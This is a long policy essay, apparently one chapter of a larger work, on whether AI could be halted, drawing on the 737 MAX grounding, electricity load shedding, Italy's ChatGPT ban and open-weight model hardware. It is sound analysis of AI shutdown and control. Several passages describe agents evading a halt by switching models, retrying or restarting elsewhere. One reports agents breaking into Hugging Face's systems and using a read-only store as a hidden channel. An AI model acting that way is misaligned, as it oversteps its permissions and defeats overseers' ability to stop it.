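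Which models a test catches also depends on its pass mark. In June, a test of only whether a model could find the flaws in the Amazon report would have caught older models from three developers. A test set at the level of Mythos 5's best work might have caught only the two products in the June directive.

Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarizes the US legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. On an ordinary reading, this covers spam filters, route planners and the software banks use to spot stolen cards. The Census Bureau's question was just as broad, and until October it gave voice recognition as an example.

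Although the definition is broad, the phrase "human-defined objectives" fits badly with a system that has begun to pursue an objective no human gave it, which is the case a halt would most need to cover. A court would probably still apply the definition, since the system's developers had given it objectives at some point, but a lawyer for a company that wanted to keep running could at least raise the objection.

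The label is also unstable. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Census Bureau changed its survey to comply. The two terms mean the same for now, but the order also asked for a proposed new legal definition by late November. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that if Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, different products could fall under the laws that use the term. The scope of a halt that used the statutory term would change with the definition.

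Imprecision alone does not defeat the argument from precedent, because the MAX order was imprecise too. Regulators grounded all 387 aircraft because they could not tell which ones were unsafe to fly, though most would have landed safely on any given day. Imprecision does more harm when the order covers a general-purpose model. Wrongly grounding an aircraft makes an airline cancel some flights, while wrongly halting a general-purpose model stops work in many unrelated fields, and officials would have little idea in advance which work it was.

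### Electricity as a comparison

Electricity may be a fairer comparison than an airliner. Far more depends on electricity than on AI, and grid operators still cut off people's power on purpose.

They do so because generation must match consumption at every moment. When a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls. If it falls too far, equipment disconnects automatically to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. Operators first call on reserves and on factories that have agreed to cut consumption for payment. If that is not enough, they cut power to some districts to keep the others supplied, a practice called load shedding. In a slow emergency, they rotate the cuts so that each district loses power for an hour or two. In a fast one, automatic switches disconnect blocks of customers when the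 frequency falls to set levels. Planners try to exempt lines that serve hospitals and emergency services.

A grid operator can shed load with only switches and a list of priority customers, without defining electricity or judging how anyone uses it. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks society could halt AI, because it means a technology with countless uses can still have a manageable number of places to stop it.

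At 12:33 in the afternoon on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off everyone at once. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, the entire load in both countries, and restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. The blackout affected around 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, and Power Peak Digest lists homes, hospitals and transport among the things it hit. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, so nobody had time to decide whose supply to keep on. Automatic equipment disconnected the peninsula from its neighbours, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* credits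 this with keeping the rest of Europe supplied.

Two countries thus lost a general-purpose technology completely and had it back within a day, a much shorter interruption than any grounding. The operators restored the supply long before anybody could fully explain the failure. Their expert panel published its final report almost eleven months later, in March 2026, and attributed the blackout to a combination of many interacting factors (ENTSO-E, 2026). The FAA could keep the MAX on the ground until it was satisfied with the repair, but when everyone needs a technology, there is enormous pressure to restore it first and finish the investigation afterwards. A government that halted all AI after people had come to depend on it would face the same pressure.

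A developer can ration a hosted model much as an operator rations power. The milder measures in the AI Kill Switch Act would amount to such rationing, and the secretary would have to consider whether any of them could disrupt critical infrastructure. The staged return of Mythos 5 in June was also a form of rationing.

Prioritizing critical users during a halt would be difficult partly because a developer knows less about its customers than a grid operator does. A grid engineer can see which line feeds a hospital, but the hospital may reach a model through a software supplier that rents it from a cloud firm, and the developer then sees only the supplier's account. Firms could solve this with a register of priority users that each supplier passes up the chain, but they would have to set it up before an emergency.

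A deeper problem with exempting priority users from a shutdown is that the service they keep may itself be faulty. A hospital that stays connected while a grid operator sheds load still receives good electricity, but a hospital that keeps access when a developer cuts off most users because it distrusts the model receives that model's output. This is acceptable if the danger comes from strangers misusing the model. If the fault is in the model itself, it is especially important that priority users stop running it.

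The comparison with electricity also fails in two ways that make AI harder to halt. First, models can be copied, unlike electricity. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it on hardware they already own, whatever its developer does, whereas a household with its own generator must keep buying fuel. Second, electricity has a grid operator who can see the whole system and is responsible for keeping it in balance. Each developer has a similar role for its own hosted models, but nobody has that role for AI in general.

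However, a technology is easier to halt while it is new. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the electrification of the United States from 1894 to 1930, and in those decades people rebuilt factories, hospitals and homes around the new supply. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and people depend on them far less than on electricity. This is one of the better reasons to think that a halt is possible today.

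### Objections from frontier-only halts and slow adoption

Someone who accepts all this may still argue that generality matters little, because a halt needs to cover only frontier models or dangerous ones. Hardly anyone wants to switch off spam filters. The FAA grounded the MAX without having to define "aircraft", and a government can likewise act against a handful of models from a few companies and leave the rest of AI alone. The AI Kill Switch Act takes this approach, as would most laws that have any chance of passing.

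This reply works for a single model or developer. The June directive's target was easy to identify. The reply works less well for a halt on all models above a threshold, because the number of dangerous models grows. Barnett and colleagues hope that a regime for halting AI could exempt consumer computers, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous activities have come to need very little computing. Progress in AI makes both more likely. As smaller models gain abilities that only the largest once had, a government must either lower its threshold, and so cover more and more ordinary software, or leave dangerous models below it.

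A narrow halt also has wide effects, because each frontier model has many uses. Darren Guccione, head of the security firm Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few frontier models, while large ones can afford to use more suppliers. An order against three or four products could therefore interrupt work in most sectors, even if it were as short and clear as the FAA's. A better definition of what the order covers would not prevent that disruption.

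A different objection is that AI's general-purpose nature is reassuring. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building usable products, and adopting them. Methods may advance very fast, but organizations adopt them only as quickly as they can retrain staff, change procedures and satisfy regulators, and adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the whole building. If AI follows this course, society will not depend on it heavily for a long time, and a halt will remain tolerable while governments prepare for one.

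The surveys mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor on depth of use. Hours of use are short, few business functions use AI, and the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected only modest effects over the next three years, with productivity up by 1.4% and employment down by 0.7%. Growth has also been steady. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that just over 20% of firms planned to use AI in the first half of this year, and by the end of June the Census Bureau's figure was 21.7%.

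The evidence on speed supports them less. The Census Bureau's figure rose by 7.3 percentage points in less than eleven months. At that rate, half of US firms would be using AI by late 2029. That would be faster than electrification, which took 36 years, though the two are only loosely comparable because a firm can try a chatbot far more quickly than it could electrify a factory. Firms are also using AI more for work that informs important decisions. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small businesses that had been through its own training programme, so they are hardly typical. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), the share of AI users in this group applying it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. But only 18% of the users had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

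Even if slow adoption lasts, it only limits the harm that a halt would do to users. It does not settle which systems an order covers. Adoption is also slow only on average. Most firms could give up an hour and a half of AI a week without much trouble, but a few may already rely on it for work they can no longer do any other way, and a survey that counts every firm once will not reveal which they are.

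## What people can use instead

How much a halt would hurt AI's users depends mostly on what they could use instead. The substitute could be another AI model, such as a rival's product or an older version from the same developer, or a non-AI fallback, meaning people, older software or manual procedures that can do the task. A translation agency that loses one chatbot can open another within minutes. If every chatbot stops, its staff have to translate by hand, and an agency that has let its translators go has to find some.

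If a government halts one model, users lose little because they can move to a rival. But anyone misusing the halted model can move too, so the danger may continue. Halting every model prevents this but leaves ordinary users with only non-AI alternatives.

When regulators grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, airlines could remove the danger by switching to other types of aircraft, which did the same job without the MAX's faulty software. Halting all AI would be like grounding every airliner and leaving people with trains, ships and telephone calls.

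### Agents that switch models

Switching is especially easy for an agent, because the program that runs it calls the model over a network and can call a different one instead. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that if his connection to OpenAI failed, he could switch to Anthropic, then to models from Amazon, Google or xAI, and finally to a Chinese model if no American one was available. Such a program may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and is often spread across several computers. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop it.

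That is too pessimistic for most agents. An agent needs a paid account with each commercial provider it uses, so providers that cooperate can shut out an agent they have identified. Anyone with access to the agent's program can also stop it directly. But Nguyen is right that cutting off one model isn't enough when the program can call others. Perez likewise warns that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. He wants the law to require a working way to stop an agent at every site where that is possible, and to provide emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure.

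Replacing a halted model removes the danger if training gave that model a harmful tendency its rivals lack. The danger remains if it comes from a criminal user or from instructions stored in the agent program, because any sufficiently capable model could be used in the same way. The jailbreak that led to the June directive was closer to the second case, since rival models could find the same software flaws. Nguyen goes further and argues that a model without its agent program cannot be rogue at all. This overlooks harmful tendencies in the weights, which the model would still have in any program that called it.

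Businesses have good reasons to make switching between AI models easy. In ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester advises companies to use models from several providers and keep fallback procedures, so that one provider's failure does not stop their work. But software that switches a bank to another model during an outage could also keep a harmful agent running during a halt.

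### What a halt costs a user

A rough calculation shows how much the substitute matters. For any one use of AI,

cost of the halt = *V* × (1 − *s*) × *d*,

where *V* is the daily value of the use, *s* is the share of that value that the best remaining substitute keeps, and *d* is the number of days. Suppose a company gets $100,000 of value a day from a model and the halt lasts 20 days, about as long as Fable 5's absence in June. All the figures in this example are invented.

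| Best remaining substitute | Value kept | Value lost | Cost over 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival model | 95% | 5% | $100,000 |
| Non-AI fallback, with staff and skills in place | 60% | 40% | $800,000 |
| Non-AI fallback, after staff and skills have gone | 30% | 70% | $1,400,000 |

Halting all models costs this company eight times as much as halting one. Once the company has let its fallback decay, halting them all costs fourteen times as much, even though the AI is worth no more to it than before.

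The substitute also affects how much harm a halt prevents. Suppose this company is the only legitimate user and the danger would cause $1 million of harm over the 20 days. If only one model stops, nine-tenths of that harm moves to a rival model, so the halt prevents $100,000 of harm and costs the same amount. Halting all models costs $800,000 but prevents the whole $1 million, so it is worth doing. Once the fallback has decayed, the company manages less well without AI, so the same halt costs $1.4 million and does more harm than the $1 million it prevents.

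A company-wide average obscures the few tasks for which the company has no substitute, and money is a poor measure of what a hospital loses. The loss per day also changes as a halt goes on. People can postpone many tasks for a few hours with almost no harm, but over several weeks they may relearn an old procedure or wear themselves out following it.

The harm to users also makes a company more reluctant to shut down its own AI. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, a research organization, told USA Today that shutting off a data centre stops everything running there, not just the rogue agent, and that a company may have no good reason to do it unless it is liable for damage caused by leaving the centre on. Good substitutes would reduce customers' losses and make the decision easier.

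### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 let economists study what people do when they lose access to a model. The country's data protection authority imposed the ban on 31 March over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after responding to the concerns. The economists measured the change among Italians after the ban and subtracted the change over the same period among people in nearby countries who had kept ChatGPT. This removes the effect of anything that happened in all the countries at once.

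*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports the most dramatic result. The study followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, and only developers who named an employer or other organization on their profile. About 2.4% of these developers published a release on an ordinary day, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity showed no statistically significant change.

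The fall disappeared when the same economists enlarged the study. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which replaces the earlier paper, used data on more than 36,000 developers and added Spain to the comparison. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output over the first four working days of the ban, except that Italians closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests). Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. They may have benefited from not having to deal with ChatGPT's mistakes, or from having one less distraction.

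*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over 16 weeks, covering 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal. It counted new projects, changes to code and proposed changes. This activity was 6.4% lower in Italy during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. Among the least experienced quarter of developers, it was 15.2% lower, while the others showed no significant change.

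The two teams therefore disagree about whether beginners did better or worse without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the earlier research covered too short a period, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a fall of 7.9% in the first week of the ban. The teams also chose different comparison countries and measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a developer produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much. Neither team found more than a modest loss for developers as a whole.

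Many Italians kept using ChatGPT during Italy's ban by hiding their location. One way to do this is with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that the ban raised Google's 0-to-100 index of VPN searches in Italy by 52 points on the first working day. Over the week, the number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%. These workarounds were possible because OpenAI was still running the model for everyone else. A VPN can't restore access when a developer withdraws a model worldwide, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

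It is less clear whether Italians could turn to rival models. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard did not reach the EU until July 2023, nor Claude until May 2024. Their account is more convincing because it gives specific dates. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for completing code. To see whether developers had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages that it did not. Activity fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They concluded that few developers had switched. Switching would produce a difference in this direction, but this one is too small, given the statistical uncertainty, to show whether it happened.

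During Italy's ban, people thus had a mixture of substitutes, including their old ways of working, Copilot and illicit access to ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people could have come to depend on it. A modest loss under those conditions is weak evidence about the effects of halting all AI today.

Share prices changed more than the programmers' output did. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares of Italian firms with more exposure to the technology underperformed those of less exposed firms by around 9% during the ban. But share prices reflect expectations about many years, and investors may have feared lasting restrictions more than a month of lost work. Financial analysts in Italy also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, which is a more direct sign of disruption.

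### Outages

Outages provide more recent evidence, because each one withdraws a service without warning. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), the network-testing firm Ookla counted six major disruption days across leading AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counted as a major disruption for a service when American users filed more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two.

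Stock trading falls within minutes when ChatGPT goes down. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared five-minute intervals inside and outside ChatGPT outages and found that small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages. Professor Lin's team at Singapore Management University puts the fall at roughly 10% of average trading volume. Lin compares this with earlier research on an American power cut, after which trading fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day. The comparison overstates ChatGPT's importance, because a ChatGPT outage can affect all its users at once, while the power cut affected only 0.5% of the country's electricity customers.

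Outages like these can't show how well people manage without AI, because an investor can postpone a trade for an hour instead of using a rival model or a non-AI fallback. In a halt lasting weeks, people couldn't postpone most work.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, rival services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI failed together, with disruptions lasting two to three hours, according to ITPro. Users filed more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT alone (IBTimes Australia, *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*). Cursor, a programming tool, also had problems, even though it draws on models from several providers. Its makers blamed the failures of Grok and Claude.

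Rivals may fail together because they share equipment. SpaceX said an outage at its Memphis computing centre caused the Grok failure, and apologized to the other companies that use its computers. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, though neither company has fully explained what happened that morning. OpenAI blamed its failure on a routing error.

Some users suspected instead that people leaving Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT. Nobody has confirmed this, but the same thing could happen in a halt. A rival can provide 95% of a use's value only if it has enough computing power to serve the extra customers. Capacity was hardly a problem in June 2026, when Fable 5 was three days old, but it could be a serious one if a government halted all of a large developer's models after years of heavy use.

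### Whether people keep their skills

A non-AI fallback also needs people who can still do the work. The most direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of about a fifth.

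The result is worrying but uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be slight or severe. Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The review's search found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The experienced doctors' rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate after removal differed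 significantly from its rate before AI.

Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegians had given it up entirely. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI completely. If so, their performance would be worst at the start of a halt and recover as they got used to working without it.

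This hopeful reading calls for caution. Norway's experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes a modest decline easy to miss. In both countries, the doctors still carried out every examination themselves. If AI does an entire task for years, a firm may stop employing anyone who knows how to do it, and colonoscopy studies can't show how long it would take to recover from that.

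Beginners may also never acquire the skill. Bonabi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Bastani and others in which learners who practised with a language model did worse on a later test without it than learners who practised alone. But in Bonabi and colleagues' own data, developers in Italy took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping them learn, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

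### Could organizations still go back?

Most organizations could probably still go back to working without AI, because most use it lightly and many of the people who did the work before are presumably still there. Italy's programmers lost several percent of their output at most. For a firm that uses AI lightly and still has those people, even a halt of all AI would be expensive and inconvenient, but not disastrous.

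A company that built its product on a language model has no older method to return to. A company that does have one may need extra staff to use it. It could hire temporary workers if it were the only company affected, but in a halt of all AI, its competitors would be trying to hire the same people at the same time.

Going back to earlier methods may also be inadequate because the world has changed. Derek Bambauer, a colleague of Nguyen's, told USA Today that a kill switch could deprive society of AI's help in defending against cyberattacks. A security team could return to the methods it used in 2022, but if attackers kept using open-weight models in defiance of the halt, it would face much stronger attacks than it did then.

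### Keeping a fallback ready

Developers could make a halt less disruptive by keeping a weaker but more trusted model in reserve for each important use. If a developer learned that it could no longer trust its newest model with cyber-defence, it would send its cyber-defence customers' requests to an older model, with instructions already rewritten to suit that model. The customers would put human security experts on call. The developer and its customers would have tested the switch in advance. The rules that require hospitals to have backup power are a precedent.

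A reserve model helps only if the halt leaves it running. An older model from the same developer is enough when a government halts one model, and may be enough when it halts all models above some threshold. If the government halts everything the developer makes, the reserve has to come from another company. The reserve may also have the fault that prompted the halt, especially if the same developer trained it by similar methods. Somebody also has to keep enough hardware available to run it for all the customers who would suddenly need it.

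If a halt covers all general-purpose AI, only a non-AI fallback will work. Perez includes such fallbacks in his plans for closing the gaps in the law. A more specific proposal would require critical organizations to show that they can run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed error limits.

A chemical plant could list in advance the events, such as corrupted sensor data, that require staff to switch the AI off. The operator on duty would have the authority to do so without waiting for a distant technical team. In drills, the plant would measure how long staff took to stabilize the process by hand, perhaps against a target of 30 minutes. It would also record their errors and the share of staff who had taken part.

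AI in process plants now mostly recommends settings and filters alarms. Separate safety systems shut the process down when they detect danger signs such as high pressure, and these would keep working if the AI were halted. The weak point is that some operators may never have run the process without the AI's advice, and a drill would reveal this before an emergency.

A seventy-two-hour drill can expose forgotten procedures and missing staff, but it is much shorter than the nineteen-day June withdrawal or the twenty-month US grounding of the MAX. People can work double shifts for three days but not for months. A drill at one organization is also easier than a real halt because the organization's suppliers and customers still have their AI.

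Few organizations will pay for this preparation unless they have to. In the invented example, keeping the fallback at 60% rather than letting it decline to 30% saves the company $600,000 in a 20-day halt of all AI. If the company expects such a halt once in ten years, the preparation is worth $60,000 a year to it, which might not cover one experienced employee's salary. The public gains more than the company, because a government is more likely to order a necessary halt if users can cope with it. This is a good argument for legally requiring fallbacks, at least for hospitals and power companies.

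## Software that can be copied and restarted elsewhere

Every Boeing 737 MAX has a serial number and is in one place with one operator at any moment. An airline that wants another has to order it from Boeing and wait. A model's weights are a file, which anyone who has it can duplicate with a single command. The copies are identical, and no register records how many exist. This threatens the second condition behind the MAX grounding, that every unit is with a known operator who obeys, because an authority may stop a model in one place while somebody starts a copy in another.

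How much copying matters depends on what people do with the copy. They can hold it as a file on a disk, run it on processors to get answers, perhaps for one person, or serve it to thousands or millions of people at once. A halt can leave copies of a model on many disks and still end nearly all use of it. Similarly, airlines kept all the aircraft that the FAA grounded in 2019, and the grounding worked because none of them carried passengers. People who argue that nobody can halt AI often treat holding, running and serving a model as the same thing, so they count one surviving file as a failed halt.

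An airline can't secretly fly a grounded airliner, but someone may be able to secretly run a stored model, depending on the equipment it needs.

### What it takes to copy and run a large model

Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral AI, is a good test case because it is very large and open-weight. It has about one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October 2026.

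Suppose each parameter takes up one byte of storage. Then

file size = 10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte.

A byte is 8 bits, so over a connection that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second,

copying time = 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes.

To run at a practical speed, the whole model has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialized processors that do most AI computing. Nvidia's widely used H200 has 141 gigabytes, according to Spheron, a company that rents them out. The 1,000-gigabyte model therefore needs eight H200s. Together they have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the text the model is processing.

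Developers can store each number more or less precisely, which changes all three results:

| Bytes per parameter | File size | Copying time at 1 gigabit per second | H200s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 terabytes | 4 hours 27 minutes | 15 |
| 1 | 1 terabyte | 2 hours 13 minutes | 8 |
| ½ | 0.5 terabytes | 1 hour 7 minutes | 4 |

These estimates agree with what developers and cloud firms report. Every example in Large 4's documentation uses eight processors. An earlier Mistral model with 675 billion parameters also runs on one machine with eight H200s, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. At one byte per parameter, that model's file is about 675 gigabytes, and Spheron tells customers to allow one to two hours to download it.

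Large 4 does less calculation than its size suggests. Its designers divided much of it into 128 parts, called experts, and at each step the model uses only four of them plus one that is always active, so about 52 billion parameters are in use at a time. But the next step may need different experts, so all trillion parameters have to stay in memory. The design therefore doesn't make the model much easier to fit on a small machine.

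Serving many people takes far more equipment. Spheron's sample configuration for the 675-billion-parameter model allows one eight-processor machine to work on 64 requests at a time. At that rate, a million simultaneous requests would need 15,625 machines, or 125,000 processors. The limit of 64 is a setting, and a skilled operator might get several times as much from each machine, but the total would still be tens of thousands of processors. An H200 can draw up to 700 watts, so eight can draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric heaters, and 125,000 can draw up to 87.5 megawatts, not counting cooling.

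Even a very large model can be copied cheaply onto a portable drive. A university department or medium-sized company could own a machine capable of running it privately, and anyone with a payment card could rent one, but serving the model to the public requires an industrial-scale facility. Mistral's licence also distinguishes between these uses. Companies may run Large 4 and use it commercially, but anyone offering it to others as a service needs a separate licence.

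Smaller models are much harder to track. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Under a halt of all general-purpose AI, the highest of the five levels, anyone who has a copy of such a model can, in practice, run it.

### How long a halt lasts before an open model catches up

Halting the best hosted models would matter less if people could download equally good ones, and in September 2026 they almost could. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score. On 1 September, the best open-weight model was five points behind the best closed one. The average gap has been eight points, or about four months of progress.

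Mozilla also made its own estimate, using data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task a model can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. This gave a lag of about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open models can. Mozilla puts the doubling time for open models at only 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about eleven months. That is probably too simple, because the gap tends to widen again whenever a closed developer releases something new. Mozilla campaigns for open software and would like the gap to be small, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

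Large 4 is one of the newest large open models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three weeks of extra training had raised the model's scores in programming and cyber-defence. By Mistral's account, it has the highest score of any Western open-weight model on one general index, though Chinese open models score higher. Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real cyberattacks easier.

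The lag gives a government a time limit. If it withdraws a hosted model because of something the model can do, it can expect an open model of similar general ability about four months after the hosted model's release. The nineteen-day withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 ended well within that period because it began three days after the model's release. A halt as long as the twenty-month US grounding of the MAX would last five times as long as the lag. A government also has less time if the fault is discovered late. If it withdraws a model three months after release, it may have only a month before an open equivalent appears.

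The lag varies widely around the average, depending on the ability. In June, according to Anthropic's own tests, an open-weight model could already find the software flaws that had worried the government, so there was no lag for that ability. The lag also matters less if only one developer's model has the fault.

A government could keep a halt from losing its effect over time by also forbidding the release of dangerous open-weight models. The obstacles are political, because the ban would have to bind developers in France and China as well as the United States. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle.

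A developer can do much less after releasing a model's weights. The Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) relays Mistral's warning that the protections on its own service do not automatically come with a downloaded copy, and that whoever runs the copy has to add their own. If Mistral added a new classifier to its service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, people running Large 4 themselves could leave it out.

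The law is little help here either. The EU's AI Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and Mistral can't do any of these to a file on someone else's computer. It could ask Hugging Face to remove the weights, which would at least make new copies harder to find. Perez notes that none of the forty governance instruments in his survey is addressed to the platforms that distribute models.

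### Six places to interrupt an agent

An agent is harder to locate than a model, because its parts may run in different buildings and be operated by different companies. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent, and doesn't claim the list is complete.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What can continue after a stop there |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The company providing the model | The agent program may still carry out instructions it has already received |
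| The connections to tools and services | The organization using the agent | The program may retry, or use another tool |
| The server running the agent program | That organization or its cloud firm | Someone can start the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The company providing the model | The program keeps running, with requests to other services already sent |
| The accelerators | The chip maker or a regulator | Export controls limit who can acquire chips, not who can operate them |
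| The electricity supply | The power company or data centre | Effects on other systems remain, and records may be lost |

An invented example shows how an agent's work can continue after a halt. A wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The developer hosts the model, the agent program runs on a server the wholesaler rents from a cloud firm, and the program can make payments from the wholesaler's bank account. One Monday it starts on a hundred invoices. By ten o'clock it has made thirty payments and scheduled twenty more with the bank for Friday. Then an accountant notices that some of the invoices are forged and the money is going to a criminal.

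Suppose the developer stops the model from answering this customer. The program gets no further instructions, but it still sends the batch of five payments it was just given. If the wholesaler has set it up to switch models during an outage, it can then get a rival model to continue with invoice 56.

The wholesaler could instead cancel the program's access to the bank, which would block its main way of making payments. But if the program also has a company credit card number, the model may output instructions to pay with the card, or to email a clerk asking her to make the transfer.

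Shutting down the program's server stops the program, at least briefly. But cloud firms offer services that automatically replace a failed server, and the replacement will resume the program's list of tasks if the program saved it elsewhere. The model also remains available to everyone else who uses it.

The developer could switch off the model's servers, but all its other customers would lose the model too. The wholesaler's program would still be running, and would repeat its request every few seconds until a model responded or somebody closed the program.

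A government can do hardly anything about the chips at short notice. It can forbid the sale of more accelerators to a cloud firm, but the ones already installed will keep working.

Finally, the data centre's operator could cut the electricity. If the model and the program are in different buildings, cutting power to the model's building leaves the program running. Cutting power to the program's building stops the program, but may destroy the record of which suppliers it has paid.

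None of these measures recovers the money already sent. The bank's computers are not part of the agent, so the bank will still make the twenty queued payments on Friday unless somebody telephones to cancel them.

Perez uses the six places to explain why a single kill switch isn't enough, and the example supports him. It also shows that a partial stop can be enough if people choose the right places. The wholesaler should first cancel the program's access to the bank and the card, warn the clerks, and call the bank about Friday's payments. Then it can save the records and shut down the program. This takes perhaps half an hour and needs no help from the developer, the chip maker or the power company. For the lowest level of halt, stopping one agent, having several places to intervene is mostly an advantage.

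Copying becomes a problem when no single organization controls enough of the places where someone could intervene. In the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, one such place was a shared store of software components. The agents were supposed to read the store but not change it, yet they used it to communicate. Closing it would have cut them off from one another, but someone first had to know they were using it this way.

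A large developer may also lose track of its own installations. Second Thoughts points out that OpenAI and Microsoft were probably running GPT-4 in experimental internal services that nobody had systematically listed. An engineer ordered to stop every copy could easily miss one of those, even if nobody had tried to hide it.

According to Perez, no law in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none provides for stopping an agent in several places at once. The companies that jointly run an agent also have no legal obligation to cooperate in stopping it. They may well do so voluntarily, but the history of computer security suggests that voluntary cooperation has limits.

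### Conficker, a program that outlived its makers

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. It began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Its makers could send new instructions to infected machines through web addresses that the worm generated each day, 250 in early versions and 50,000 in a later one.

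No authority could clean all the infected computers, so antivirus firms, internet service providers and the organizations that manage web addresses formed a coalition to block the worm's addresses. Perez quotes a participant as saying the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit".

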